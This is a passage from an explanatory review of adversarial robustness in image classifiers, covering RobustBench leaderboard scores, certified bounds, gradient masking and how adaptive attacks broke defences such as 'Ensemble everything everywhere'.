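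The case for dropping FAB is stronger, because it added nothing on the k-winners-take-all network either. But four networks are a small sample, and in 2020 FAB was the strongest single attack in the test on several CIFAR-10 defences.

Pan and colleagues propose replacing all four attacks with Constraint Relaxation, a single targeted gradient attack that temporarily exceeds the budget. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, it allows changes of up to 12 for the first ten steps, then returns to 8. Ten steps later it lowers the limit to 4 for one step, then allows 8 again. The next cycle uses limits of 10, 8 and 6, and later cycles stay even closer to 8. The larger limit lets the search get past places where an ordinary attack would get stuck. The attack succeeds only if the image still fools the network after every change has been cut back to 8 or less.

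Pan and colleagues tested their attack on 105 RobustBench models under the L-infinity norm. It had a higher success rate than AutoAttack on 95 of them, with about 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. These results make it a good choice for quickly testing models like those on the leaderboard. They are weaker evidence that it could replace AutoAttack for new kinds of defence, because the attack relies on gradients throughout and RobustBench's rules had already excluded many of the designs that make gradients misleading.

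## How well do the best classifiers score, and how far can the scores be trusted?

A CIFAR-10 network with standard training labels about 95% of clean test images correctly, but none once AutoAttack has altered them. The best defended network on the RobustBench leaderboard still labels nearly three quarters of the attacked images correctly. Each score under attack is an upper limit on the network's robustness, and later attacks have lowered several of them.

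### The current leaders

| Test set and L-infinity budget | Leading network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

A WideResNet-94-16 is a residual network with 94 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic design. Swin-L is a vision transformer, and MeanSparse is an add-on for adversarially trained networks. The CIFAR scores are the lowest that RobustBench lists for these networks. The ImageNet score, which Bunzel reports, comes from AutoAttack alone. It can't be compared with the other two because the budget is half as large.

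The leaderboard has changed little since. In July 2026, Bunzel found that its newest model dated from 2024. Recent papers on training methods mostly test much smaller networks. Gonçalves and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-34-10, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) used a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28-10.

Higher scores exist outside the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports robust accuracy of 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100, both under AutoAttack at 8/255. These scores are 1.3 and 1.4 points above the top leaderboard entries. Clean accuracy is also higher, at 95.76% and 82.45%.

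The leaders' robustness comes with lower clean accuracy. Bunzel reports that the best ordinary classifiers score 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 96.1% on CIFAR-100 and 91.0% on ImageNet, which are 6, 21 and 12 points higher than the leaders' clean scores. Part of this difference comes from better architectures and larger training sets. When Bunzel compared defended networks only with ordinary networks of identical design, the defended networks' clean accuracy was 4 to 14 points lower on average, depending on the leaderboard track.

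Combining two networks can reduce the clean accuracy lost in making a classifier robust. MixedNUTS, a 2024 system that mixes the outputs of an ordinary and a robust classifier, has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench. Its clean accuracy is almost eight points higher than the leader's, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower.

### Where the gains came from

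The adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on the same CIFAR-10 test, so the best listed score has risen by about 30 points since 2018. Much of the rise came from more training images. Adversarial training overfits badly, meaning that a network can withstand attacks on nearly all its training images and still fail on most new ones. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers made more with diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The leaderboard lists four versions of the WideResNet-70-16 that show the effect:

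| Year | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million, from a better diffusion model | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training methods also changed, so the images do not account for the whole gain. But in the 2020 paper, training the same design with additional real images raised its robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. The quality of synthetic images seems to matter more than their number, since 50 million good ones did better than 100 million worse ones.

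Wu and colleagues trained a medium-sized transformer on different proportions of real and synthetic images. With only real images, its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9%. It reached 73.8% with 90% synthetic images and 73.6% with only synthetic images, so real images added almost nothing once the network had enough synthetic ones.

Larger networks and longer training also helped. The next table shows AutoAttack results for the transformers that Wu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10.

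| Network | Training epochs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Medium (ViT-B/2) | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| Large (ViT-L/2) | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| Medium (ViT-B/2) | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| Large (ViT-L/2) | 10,000 | 74.97% |

The large network needed five times as many epochs to gain 2.8 points. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) had predicted such slow progress in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They measured how robust accuracy depends on network size, the number of images and the quality of synthetic images, and fitted formulas called scaling laws to the results. From these laws, they found that earlier researchers had divided their computing power inefficiently. By dividing it better, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record with 20% less computation for training and 70% less for running the network. Their best network, trained with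 300 million synthetic images, still leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

The same laws predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and then level off at about 90%. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the attacked images no longer match their original labels. If an attack has made a picture of a cat look like a dog, the test still counts "dog" as a mistake, so a network could get a perfect score only by giving some images labels that no longer fit them.

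This was a small study, and the 90% is an extrapolation from networks that score below 75%. The transformer result fits the prediction of slow growth, but one result slightly above the old record cannot confirm a ceiling 15 points higher. The gains on ImageNet came from other sources. By Bunzel's count, only one of the 30 defended ImageNet networks used additional data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), Singh, Croce and Hein improved results mainly by changing the architectures and the training scheme.

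### Upper and lower bounds

Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a change that no attack tried may still cause an error. A lower bound requires a proof, called a certificate, that no allowed change to an image can alter the label the network assigns to it.

For a linear classifier, the proof is simple. In the earlier example with 3,072 pixel values, no change within 8/255 could lower the score by more than 0.96. An image with a score of 1.2 therefore keeps a score of at least 0.24, so no such change can alter its label. For a deep network, one common method starts with the range of values each pixel may take and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible logit of the true class is above the highest possible logit of every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed.

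The ranges are usually wider than necessary. Suppose a pixel value can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and two units both copy it. The difference between the units is always 0, but calculating a separate range for each unit allows any difference from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers, so the method often fails to certify images whose classification no attack could change.

Networks can be trained to keep the ranges narrow, but this lowers their overall accuracy. RobustBench lists a small five-layer network from 2020 with a certified robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these figures, which are only 40 test images apart. The network labels 44.73% of clean images correctly, far below the 73.71% that the CIFAR-10 leader labels correctly under attack. RobustBench gives no certified figure for the leader, so its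 true robust accuracy could be well below 73.71%.

### When stronger attacks lowered a listed score

On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for L-infinity attacks, the lowest known robust accuracy is below the AutoAttack result for 16 of the 98 defended networks. Eleven of these are ordinary adversarially trained networks, and their scores fell by at most 0.13 points. The other five are an ensemble and four networks with an unusual component, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 11 points.

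Three entries on the two CIFAR leaderboards use MeanSparse. The add-on replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself, so that small disturbances disappear. If a feature averages 2.0 and the add-on flattens everything within 0.3 of that, then 1.8 and 2.1 both become 2.0. Within this range the gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction. A technique called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) avoids this problem. The attacker runs the real network forwards but replaces the flat step with a smooth one when calculating the gradient. Running APGD with BPDA lowered all three scores:

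| Network and test set | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under the stronger attack, every network with the MeanSparse add-on scores lower than the same network without it, although MeanSparse had appeared to add between one and two points. The ImageNet leader also uses MeanSparse, so its 62.12% may be too high as well.

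A 2021 defence followed the same pattern. It added a component based on differential equations to an existing network, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%. Adversarial examples made on the original network also fooled the new one, and combining them with AutoAttack reduced the new network's accuracy to 64.20%, below the original's 66.56%.

The smallest correction is to the CIFAR-100 leader, which fell from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image. It came from MALT, a 2024 attack by Melamed and colleagues. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only the nine highest-scoring of the 99 wrong classes in CIFAR-100. MALT picks the classes whose boundaries seem closest, using much the same estimate of distance as DeepFool, so it can find easy targets among classes with low scores. On a smaller CIFAR-100 network, MALT found six more adversarial examples than AutoAttack.

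These corrections suggest that AutoAttack's scores are reliable to within a few tenths of a point for plain adversarially trained networks. Running many more attacks on such networks, such as the 17 that Xie and colleagues ran, mostly changed the scores by similarly small amounts. This supports the scores that Wu and colleagues reported for their transformers, which have a standard design. This evidence doesn't rule out a better attack based on a new idea, and a score may be uncorrected only because nobody has tried to lower it.

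An add-on that seems to improve a top network deserves more suspicion. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes classifying images by the distance between their final-layer features and a typical point for each class, instead of using the last linear layer's decision. Wang reports that this makes several leading networks more robust. The typical points depend partly on the linear layer's predictions for the other images in the same batch, and they can jump when a prediction changes. Wang acknowledges that the design hides gradients, and therefore also tests it with attacks made on substitute models, including the original network. The 2021 defence shows that this is the right precaution, but how well it tests the design still depends on the substitutes.

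### From one budget to a whole curve

A leaderboard score gives robust accuracy at only one budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should report robust accuracy at every budget, and they provide a way to measure the quality of the attacks used to compute it.

They use minimum-norm attacks, so one run of each attack covers every budget. For each image, they keep the smallest change that any attack found, and they call the resulting curve of robust accuracy the attack frontier. Here it is for the four images used earlier to compare two attacks:

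| | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Image 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Image 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Image 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

AttackBench, an earlier benchmark from which Scionis and colleagues take the idea of a frontier, scores each attack by how close its curve comes to it. The score is

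optimality = (R − area under the attack's curve) / (R − area under the frontier)

where R is clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. In the example, clean accuracy is 100% and the frontier reaches zero at 0.6, so R is 0.6. Up to that budget, the areas are 0.375 for attack A, 0.35 for attack B and 0.30 for the frontier. Attack A therefore scores 0.225/0.30, or 75%, and attack B scores 83%. Together they score 100%.

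AttackBench scores attacks one at a time and gives each the same number of queries, meaning passes forwards or backwards through the network. This wastes computation on weak attacks and on attacks that succeed on the same images. Scionis and colleagues instead divide a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image among a pool of attacks:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For each attack, calculate how much more queries would raise the average optimality of the whole set, and divide the gain by the number of added queries.
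3. Give the queries to the attack with the largest gain per query.
4. Repeat until the total runs out or nothing improves the set.

The procedure selects the attack that raises optimality most per additional query, so it selects one that would gain 2 points from 200 more queries over one that would gain 3 points from 600. All seven attacks in the pool can target chosen wrong classes, and five can also restart from random points. One is a new version of APGD that shrinks its budget after each success and enlarges it after a failure. Under the L-infinity norm, versions of this attack received 3,200 of the first 4,000 queries.

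### The comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues used 17 defended networks to decide how to divide the queries, then tested that division on 13 others (eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet), with 1,000 images each. The table compares their 12,000-query set with AutoAttack on these 13 defences. "At least as strong" includes ties.

| | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimality, AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
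| Average optimality, new set | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| New set at least as strong over the whole curve | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| New set at least as strong at the standard budget | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Average robust accuracy at the standard budget, relative to AutoAttack | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

The improvement is clearest under the L2 norm. On one ImageNet network at the standard L2 budget, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new set of attacks. Under the L-infinity norm, which most of the leaderboard uses, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at the standard budget, so the attacks in this pool can't easily lower its scores there.

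The comparison over whole curves may favour the new set a little. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where a curve flattens, a straight line between two points on it lies above it, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The two methods also differ in how many queries they use. On these 13 defences, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image for one L-infinity budget, while the new set used up to 12,000 for all budgets together.

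The frontier depends on the attacks in the pool. An optimality of 100% means that no attack in the pool found a smaller change for any image, although a better attack might. All seven attacks follow gradients, so they could all fail against a defence that hides its gradients and still produce a high optimality score. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding black-box attacks.

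They also suggest using the curves to reject weak defences early. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, more queries can only lower the new defence's curve further. This saves computation but does not prove the new defence is worse, because both curves are upper bounds and a stronger attack might lower the established defence's curve even more.

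### How rankings change with the budget

Scionis and colleagues ranked the same networks with AutoAttack at a range of budgets. Under the L2 norm, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places. Under the L-infinity norm, all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two places.

The ranking must change somewhat as the budget grows, because at a budget of zero the networks are ranked by clean accuracy alone. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks whose L-infinity curves cross beyond the standard budget, so most of the L-infinity reordering must happen at smaller budgets. The leaderboard is therefore a better guide to how networks rank against large perturbations than against small ones.

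Changing the norm matters more. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first under L-infinity kept 66.7% accuracy at the standard budget of 8/255, but only 7.8% at the standard L1 budget of 12. A network trained against L1 attacks ranked first under L1 and third under L2, but 16th of 20 under L-infinity.

Scionis and colleagues rank defences without choosing a single budget. They compare the area under each network's curve with that of an imaginary best defence, which on each image is as robust as the real network that withstands the largest change. The method still involves a choice, because it weights all budgets equally, up to the largest that any network withstands on any image. Some of those budgets may be large enough to change what a picture shows.

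### Are the images and budgets realistic?

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the main CIFAR-10 test says little about practical applications. At 8/255, simple detection programs and human observers could identify AutoAttack's images almost perfectly. Other attacks fooled networks about as often and were much harder to detect. Gradient attacks also seemed to become easier to detect as the resolution increased, so the leaderboard's results, which come mainly from small CIFAR images, may not carry over to larger ones.

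RobustBench argues for using norm budgets because they are the most studied setting and because robustness to them is useful in security, in interpreting networks and in transferring them to new tasks. Its main aim is to separate defences that work from those that only seem to, which requires testing them all under the same rules. Tests designed for each defence can be stronger, but they take a lot of time and their results are hard to compare.

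The reply is convincing for comparing defences. A worst-case test measures whether any allowed change can fool the network, so a visible change that fools it is still a failure if nothing in the system checks for such changes. A detector would help only if it also withstood an attacker who knew about it. But the reply does not justify 8/255 in particular, and the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues separately suggests that this budget is sometimes too large.

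A high score also does not imply robustness to ordinary disturbances. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% of the images correctly, while the three networks trained for L-infinity robustness labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. However, adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of disturbance, such as noise and blur.

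## Why do some defences pass the standard test and then fail?

AutoAttack's scores are reliable for plain adversarially trained networks, but they have overestimated the robustness of several networks with unusual components. The usual reason is gradient masking, which makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist close to the input. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks follow gradients, so a defence that masks them can score well without being robust. To find out whether it is robust, researchers need an adaptive attack, designed for that defence with full knowledge of how it works.

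### Three sources of gradient masking

Defensive distillation masked gradients by making the logits so large that the softmax saturated. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified three causes of gradient masking in defences whose design makes it unavoidable.

Some defences include a step that jumps instead of changing smoothly, which leaves the gradient missing or wrong. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients shattered. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.68 both become 1111110000. Most small changes to a pixel therefore have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

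Other defences use randomness, such as resizing the image or switching off units at random, so an attack step that raises the loss on one pass may lower it on the next.

The remaining cause is a very long calculation. Some defences run a loop that cleans up the image before the network classifies it, and backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a new factor for every round of the loop. This can make the gradient too small or too large for an attacker to use. After 50 rounds, it is about 10^15 times smaller if each round halves it, or more than 600 million times larger if each round multiplies it by 1.5.

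### Replacing a step on the backward pass

The standard answer to a shattered gradient is BPDA, the technique that lowered the scores of the MeanSparse networks. Suppose a defence applies a function g to the image and then classifies the result with a network f. Designers usually choose a g that hardly changes clean images, so g(x) ≈ x. On the backward pass, the attacker can then treat g as if it did nothing:

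gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x)

For example, let g round every pixel value to the nearest 0.1, so that a pixel of 0.66 becomes 0.7. The true gradient is zero because a small change to the pixel, such as raising it to 0.67, still gives 0.7 after rounding. Suppose f's score for the true class rises with this pixel. The approximate gradient is then positive, so the attacker darkens the pixel in steps of 2/255. After the first step, the pixel is 0.652, which still rounds to 0.7. The second step lowers it to 0.644, which rounds to 0.6, and the score falls.

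If g changes the image a lot, the attacker needs another smooth function that resembles it. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual rise. In other tests, using the approximation on both the forward and backward passes worked far less well or not at all, probably because the attack then targets a network that differs from the real one.

### Averaging over randomness

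Attacks can handle a defence's randomness with expectation over transformation, the gradient averaging used in AutoAttack's version for random models. Averaging the gradient over several passes works because it approximates the gradient of the average loss over all the random choices the defence might make.

Suppose ten passes give these gradients for one pixel: 3, −2, 4, −3, 2, 3, −1, −2, 4 and 2. Their average is 1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. An attacker who used only one pass would darken it four times out of ten.

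Stochastic activation pruning is a defence that switches off random units. Its designers had tested it only with a one-step attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0%, at a budget of about 8/255, by averaging gradients over ten passes per step. Another defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet pictures. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging gradients reduced the accuracy to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

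For long loops, an attacker can often use BPDA again and skip the loop on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues also describe a change of variables. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged. The attacker then searches over z, and the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

### The nine defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The designers of all nine had argued that their defences were robust to white-box attacks, but none had offered a proof. Seven of the nine masked gradients. The budgets differ, so the rows are not directly comparable.

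| Defence | Source of masking | Images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered gradients | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | Shattered gradients, randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| Detector using distances to neighbouring images | Shattered gradients | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Switching off random units | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
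| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more probable ones | Long calculation | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, which replaces the image with a generated one | Long calculation | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven defences as completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. They could not lower the reported figures for the remaining two defences.

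Adding a masking defence to adversarial training could even make a network less robust. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone. The network was trained against its designers' own weak attack, so it had not learned to withstand a stronger one.

### Warning signs

Gradient masking often shows up when a weaker attack beats a stronger one. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

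- A one-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not succeed on every image.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed one of these signs in its designers' own results. Its accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images made using a different network.

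Testing with an unlimited budget is an especially simple check. The attacker can replace the whole image with a picture of something else, so a working attack must reduce accuracy to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that an iterative attack on a small residual network left 16% accuracy even when every pixel could take any value. On one version of the data, only the one-step FGSM reached zero. The iterative attacks had all used cross-entropy, and the researchers concluded that these attacks needed a better loss. The signs do not catch every case of masking, so a defence that shows none of them may still be masking its gradients.

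### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all papers on new defences included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them using existing techniques. Nearly all of the thirteen papers already included some form of adaptive attack, so the problem lay in how researchers used those techniques. The table gives five of the cases, all on CIFAR-10.

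| Defence | Earlier accuracy | New accuracy | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 50.0% | 0.16% | Estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small changes |
| Several networks trained to differ | 48% | 0% | Used larger steps, more steps and restarts |
| Networks combined as an error-correcting code | 57% | 5% | Removed steps that disturb the gradient |
| One detector per class | 30% | 11% | Fooled only the detector that matters |
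| Averaging over mixtures with other images | 57% | 43.9% | Averaged gradients over the randomness |

The networks trained to differ passed the test because their designers stopped the attack too early, after ten steps of a tenth of the budget each. The networks did not mask gradients. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Two more runs on each image brought it to 7%, and a different attack brought it to 0%.

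The system with one detector per class failed for another reason. It rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class flags it. The designers tried to fool all the detectors at once when they attacked it, which is much harder than necessary. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and fooled only that class's detector. They call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a more successful attack, and they found that many designers had chosen losses without this property. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search for the highest value can miss adversarial examples.

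Attacks that copy another image's features, like the one by Sabour and colleagues, proved useful against detectors. One detector adds noise to an image and checks how much the logits change. They change too much for images from the Carlini–Wagner attack and too little for images from PGD, so the detector catches both. Tramèr and colleagues gave the attacked image the same logits as a natural image of another class, and noise then changed its logits about as much as it would a natural image's. Accuracy fell to 17%, and to 0% when they also averaged over the noise.

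A few of the defences may have helped a little. The mixing defence kept 43.9% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for the same kind of adversarially trained network without it. A defence that deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image kept 15%, and removing the rebuilding step did not make the attack stronger.

No fixed set of attacks can establish robustness, because someone can always build a fragile defence that happens to stop those attacks. This applies to AutoAttack too. It had been run on four of the same thirteen defences, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. They recommend starting with the simplest possible attack on the whole defence and adding a component only when that fails.

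Tramèr and colleagues also argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *AutoAdvExBench*, using agents built on language models. One agent broke 75% of a set of exercise-style defences but only 13% of real research defences. With a stronger model, the figures were 54% and 21%. These results date from March 2025 and probably understate what current models can do.

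### A defence that combines many layers

The best-known recent case is "Ensemble everything everywhere", which Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. Because their probes could usually still read the right class from the middle layers after an attack on the output, they built a classifier that takes its answer from many layers. They did this in four steps:

1. Shrink the 32-by-32 image to widths of 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarge these copies again, and stack them with the original. The network then receives 12 channels instead of 3. Each version also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes to contrast and colour.
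2. Train an existing ImageNet network further on these stacks, with a low learning rate.
3. Train a linear probe on each layer.
4. Combine the probes' logits with a rule called CrossMax.

The usual way to combine predictions is to average the logits. An attacker can exploit this by fooling one layer so strongly that its logit outweighs all the others. CrossMax is based on an idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that one extreme bid does not set the price. It first subtracts each layer's highest logit from that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest resulting value across layers from that class's values. Finally, it takes a middle-ranking value for each class, such as the median or the third highest.

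This table shows the rule applied to a dog picture after an attack has fooled the last of three layers. Each cell lists the values for dog, cat and car.

| Layer | Logits | After subtracting each layer's highest | After subtracting each class's highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3, 1, 0 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −2, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2, 0 | 0, −3, −5 | 0, −3, −2 |
| Last | 1, 12, 0 | −11, 0, −12 | −11, 0, −9 |
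| Combined | Average: 3, 5, 0 (cat) | | Median: 0, −2, −2 (dog) |

The average gives "cat" because of the single logit of 12. CrossMax gives "dog", and would even if the attacker raised that logit to 100, so the attacker has to fool a second layer as well.

### The robustness it seemed to have

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their networks with the version of AutoAttack for random models, at a budget of 8/255:

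| Network (ResNet152) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| With CrossMax over the layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such networks, combined with CrossMax | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| The same, with light adversarial training | 78.1% | 51.3% |
| Leaderboard's best at the time | 73.7% | 42.7% |

Without any adversarial training, the combined networks came close to the CIFAR-10 record and beat the CIFAR-100 record by more than five points. With light adversarial training, using one-step attacks, they beat both records.

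The comparison makes the test look stronger than it was. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 images, so a figure of 72% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. RobustBench's rules would also have excluded the defence because its output is partly random.

The results give another reason to doubt the 46.3% figure for the CIFAR-100 network with CrossMax over its layers. AutoAttack's own count of surviving images was 30.1%. The higher figure seems to come from running the attacked images through the network once more. If so, many of them fooled the network under one random draw but not the next, which suggests that the attack did not adequately handle the randomness.

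Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought gradient masking was unlikely. When they replaced the median in CrossMax with a mean, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They would have expected a much larger drop if the robustness had come from accidental masking. But the altered network still had the random noise and both subtractions, so the test removed only one possible source of masking.

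Their other evidence was that when they attacked the network with a very large budget, the changes resembled the target class. An attack towards "apple" drew an edge down the middle of a pear and turned it into two apples, whereas an attack on an ordinary network produces what looks like noise. They proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it usually look meaningful to people.

### How adaptive attacks defeated it

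Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, found severe gradient masking in the defence, which they traced to both its randomness and the way it combines predictions. They plotted the loss around test images and found a rough surface on which gradients are a poor guide. They also ran a unit test, which tries an attack on a problem with a known solution. The attack passed only 60% of the time, so its failure to find an adversarial example doesn't show that a defence is robust.

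The table of logits shows how CrossMax can hide the gradient. The combined score for "dog" is 0 because "dog" has the highest logit in two layers. Either logit remains the highest in its layer if the attacker lowers it slightly, so the score stays at 0 and its gradient is zero. The score for "cat" depends only on the early layer, so its gradient doesn't show the attacker how to fool the middle layer. As the pixels change, a different layer can supply the median, which makes the gradient jump. With dozens of layers and new noise on every pass, this happens often.

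Standard adaptive techniques can deal with both problems. An attacker can average the gradient over many passes to reduce the effect of the noise, and can compute it through a smoother rule, such as a plain average, so that every layer contributes. Using standard techniques, Zhang and colleagues reduced robust accuracy from 61.8% under AutoAttack to about 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 47.9% to about 14% on CIFAR-100.

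Those are the corrected figures, from a February 2025 revision. The first version, from November 2024, reported robust accuracy near zero, partly because of a programming error. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that Fort found the error after he could not reproduce the attack with his own code. He examined the original code and saw that its changes to the images were too large.

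The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Each round limited its change to 8/255, but measured that change from the previous round's result instead of the original image. In Fort's replication, the total change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, enough noise to hide the picture. Zhang confirmed the error on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. Comparing each finished image with its original would have revealed the problem.

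Fort also objects that Zhang and colleagues attacked a weak version of the defence, based on a short public demonstration. He built a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of a ResNet152, attacked it within the proper budget, and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This figure is an upper bound measured by a co-inventor of the defence, and another team might lower it. Even if it holds, it is less than half the accuracy measured with AutoAttack.

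### What the defence still shows

The defence has some robustness, because it keeps 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget that reduces ordinary networks to zero. The adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues does far better, at 44%. The probe results still hold, because they concern attacks on the output alone, whereas Zhang and colleagues attacked the whole defence.

Attacks on the network also produce recognisable images, which suggests that training on several resolutions gives a network gradients that agree better with human vision. But the low accuracy under adaptive attack is strong evidence that such images don't prove robustness. An attack with a large perturbation budget can produce convincing images, such as the two apples, even on a network that fails under a small budget.

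Fort reports that some successful attacks within 8/255 also changed what people saw. At a lecture, he showed the audience an attacked picture of a house that the network labelled "road" and an attacked picture of the sea that it labelled "mountain". Most people, choosing from a short list of classes, agreed with the network. Two pictures are very little evidence, and a short list makes agreement easier. Still, the result fits the finding by Bartoldson and colleagues that attacks within this limit sometimes change what a small image actually shows.

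### Newer defences that read several layers

Researchers have continued to build on the idea, but their standards of testing vary widely. Sun and colleagues did not test their vote among middle blocks with an adaptive attack. Their detector caught 80% of attacked images on one network and 83% on the other, but the attack was not designed to evade it.

Yun and colleagues use the layers only to detect attacks. They train small networks on clean images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from the final-layer features. On an attacked image, the final features no longer match what the earlier layers computed, so some reconstructions are inaccurate. The detection score is high when the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. For example, errors of 1, 1 and 1 give a score of 0, while errors of 1, 1 and 10 give about 1.5. A second test alters the image slightly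 and measures how much the output changes relative to the features.

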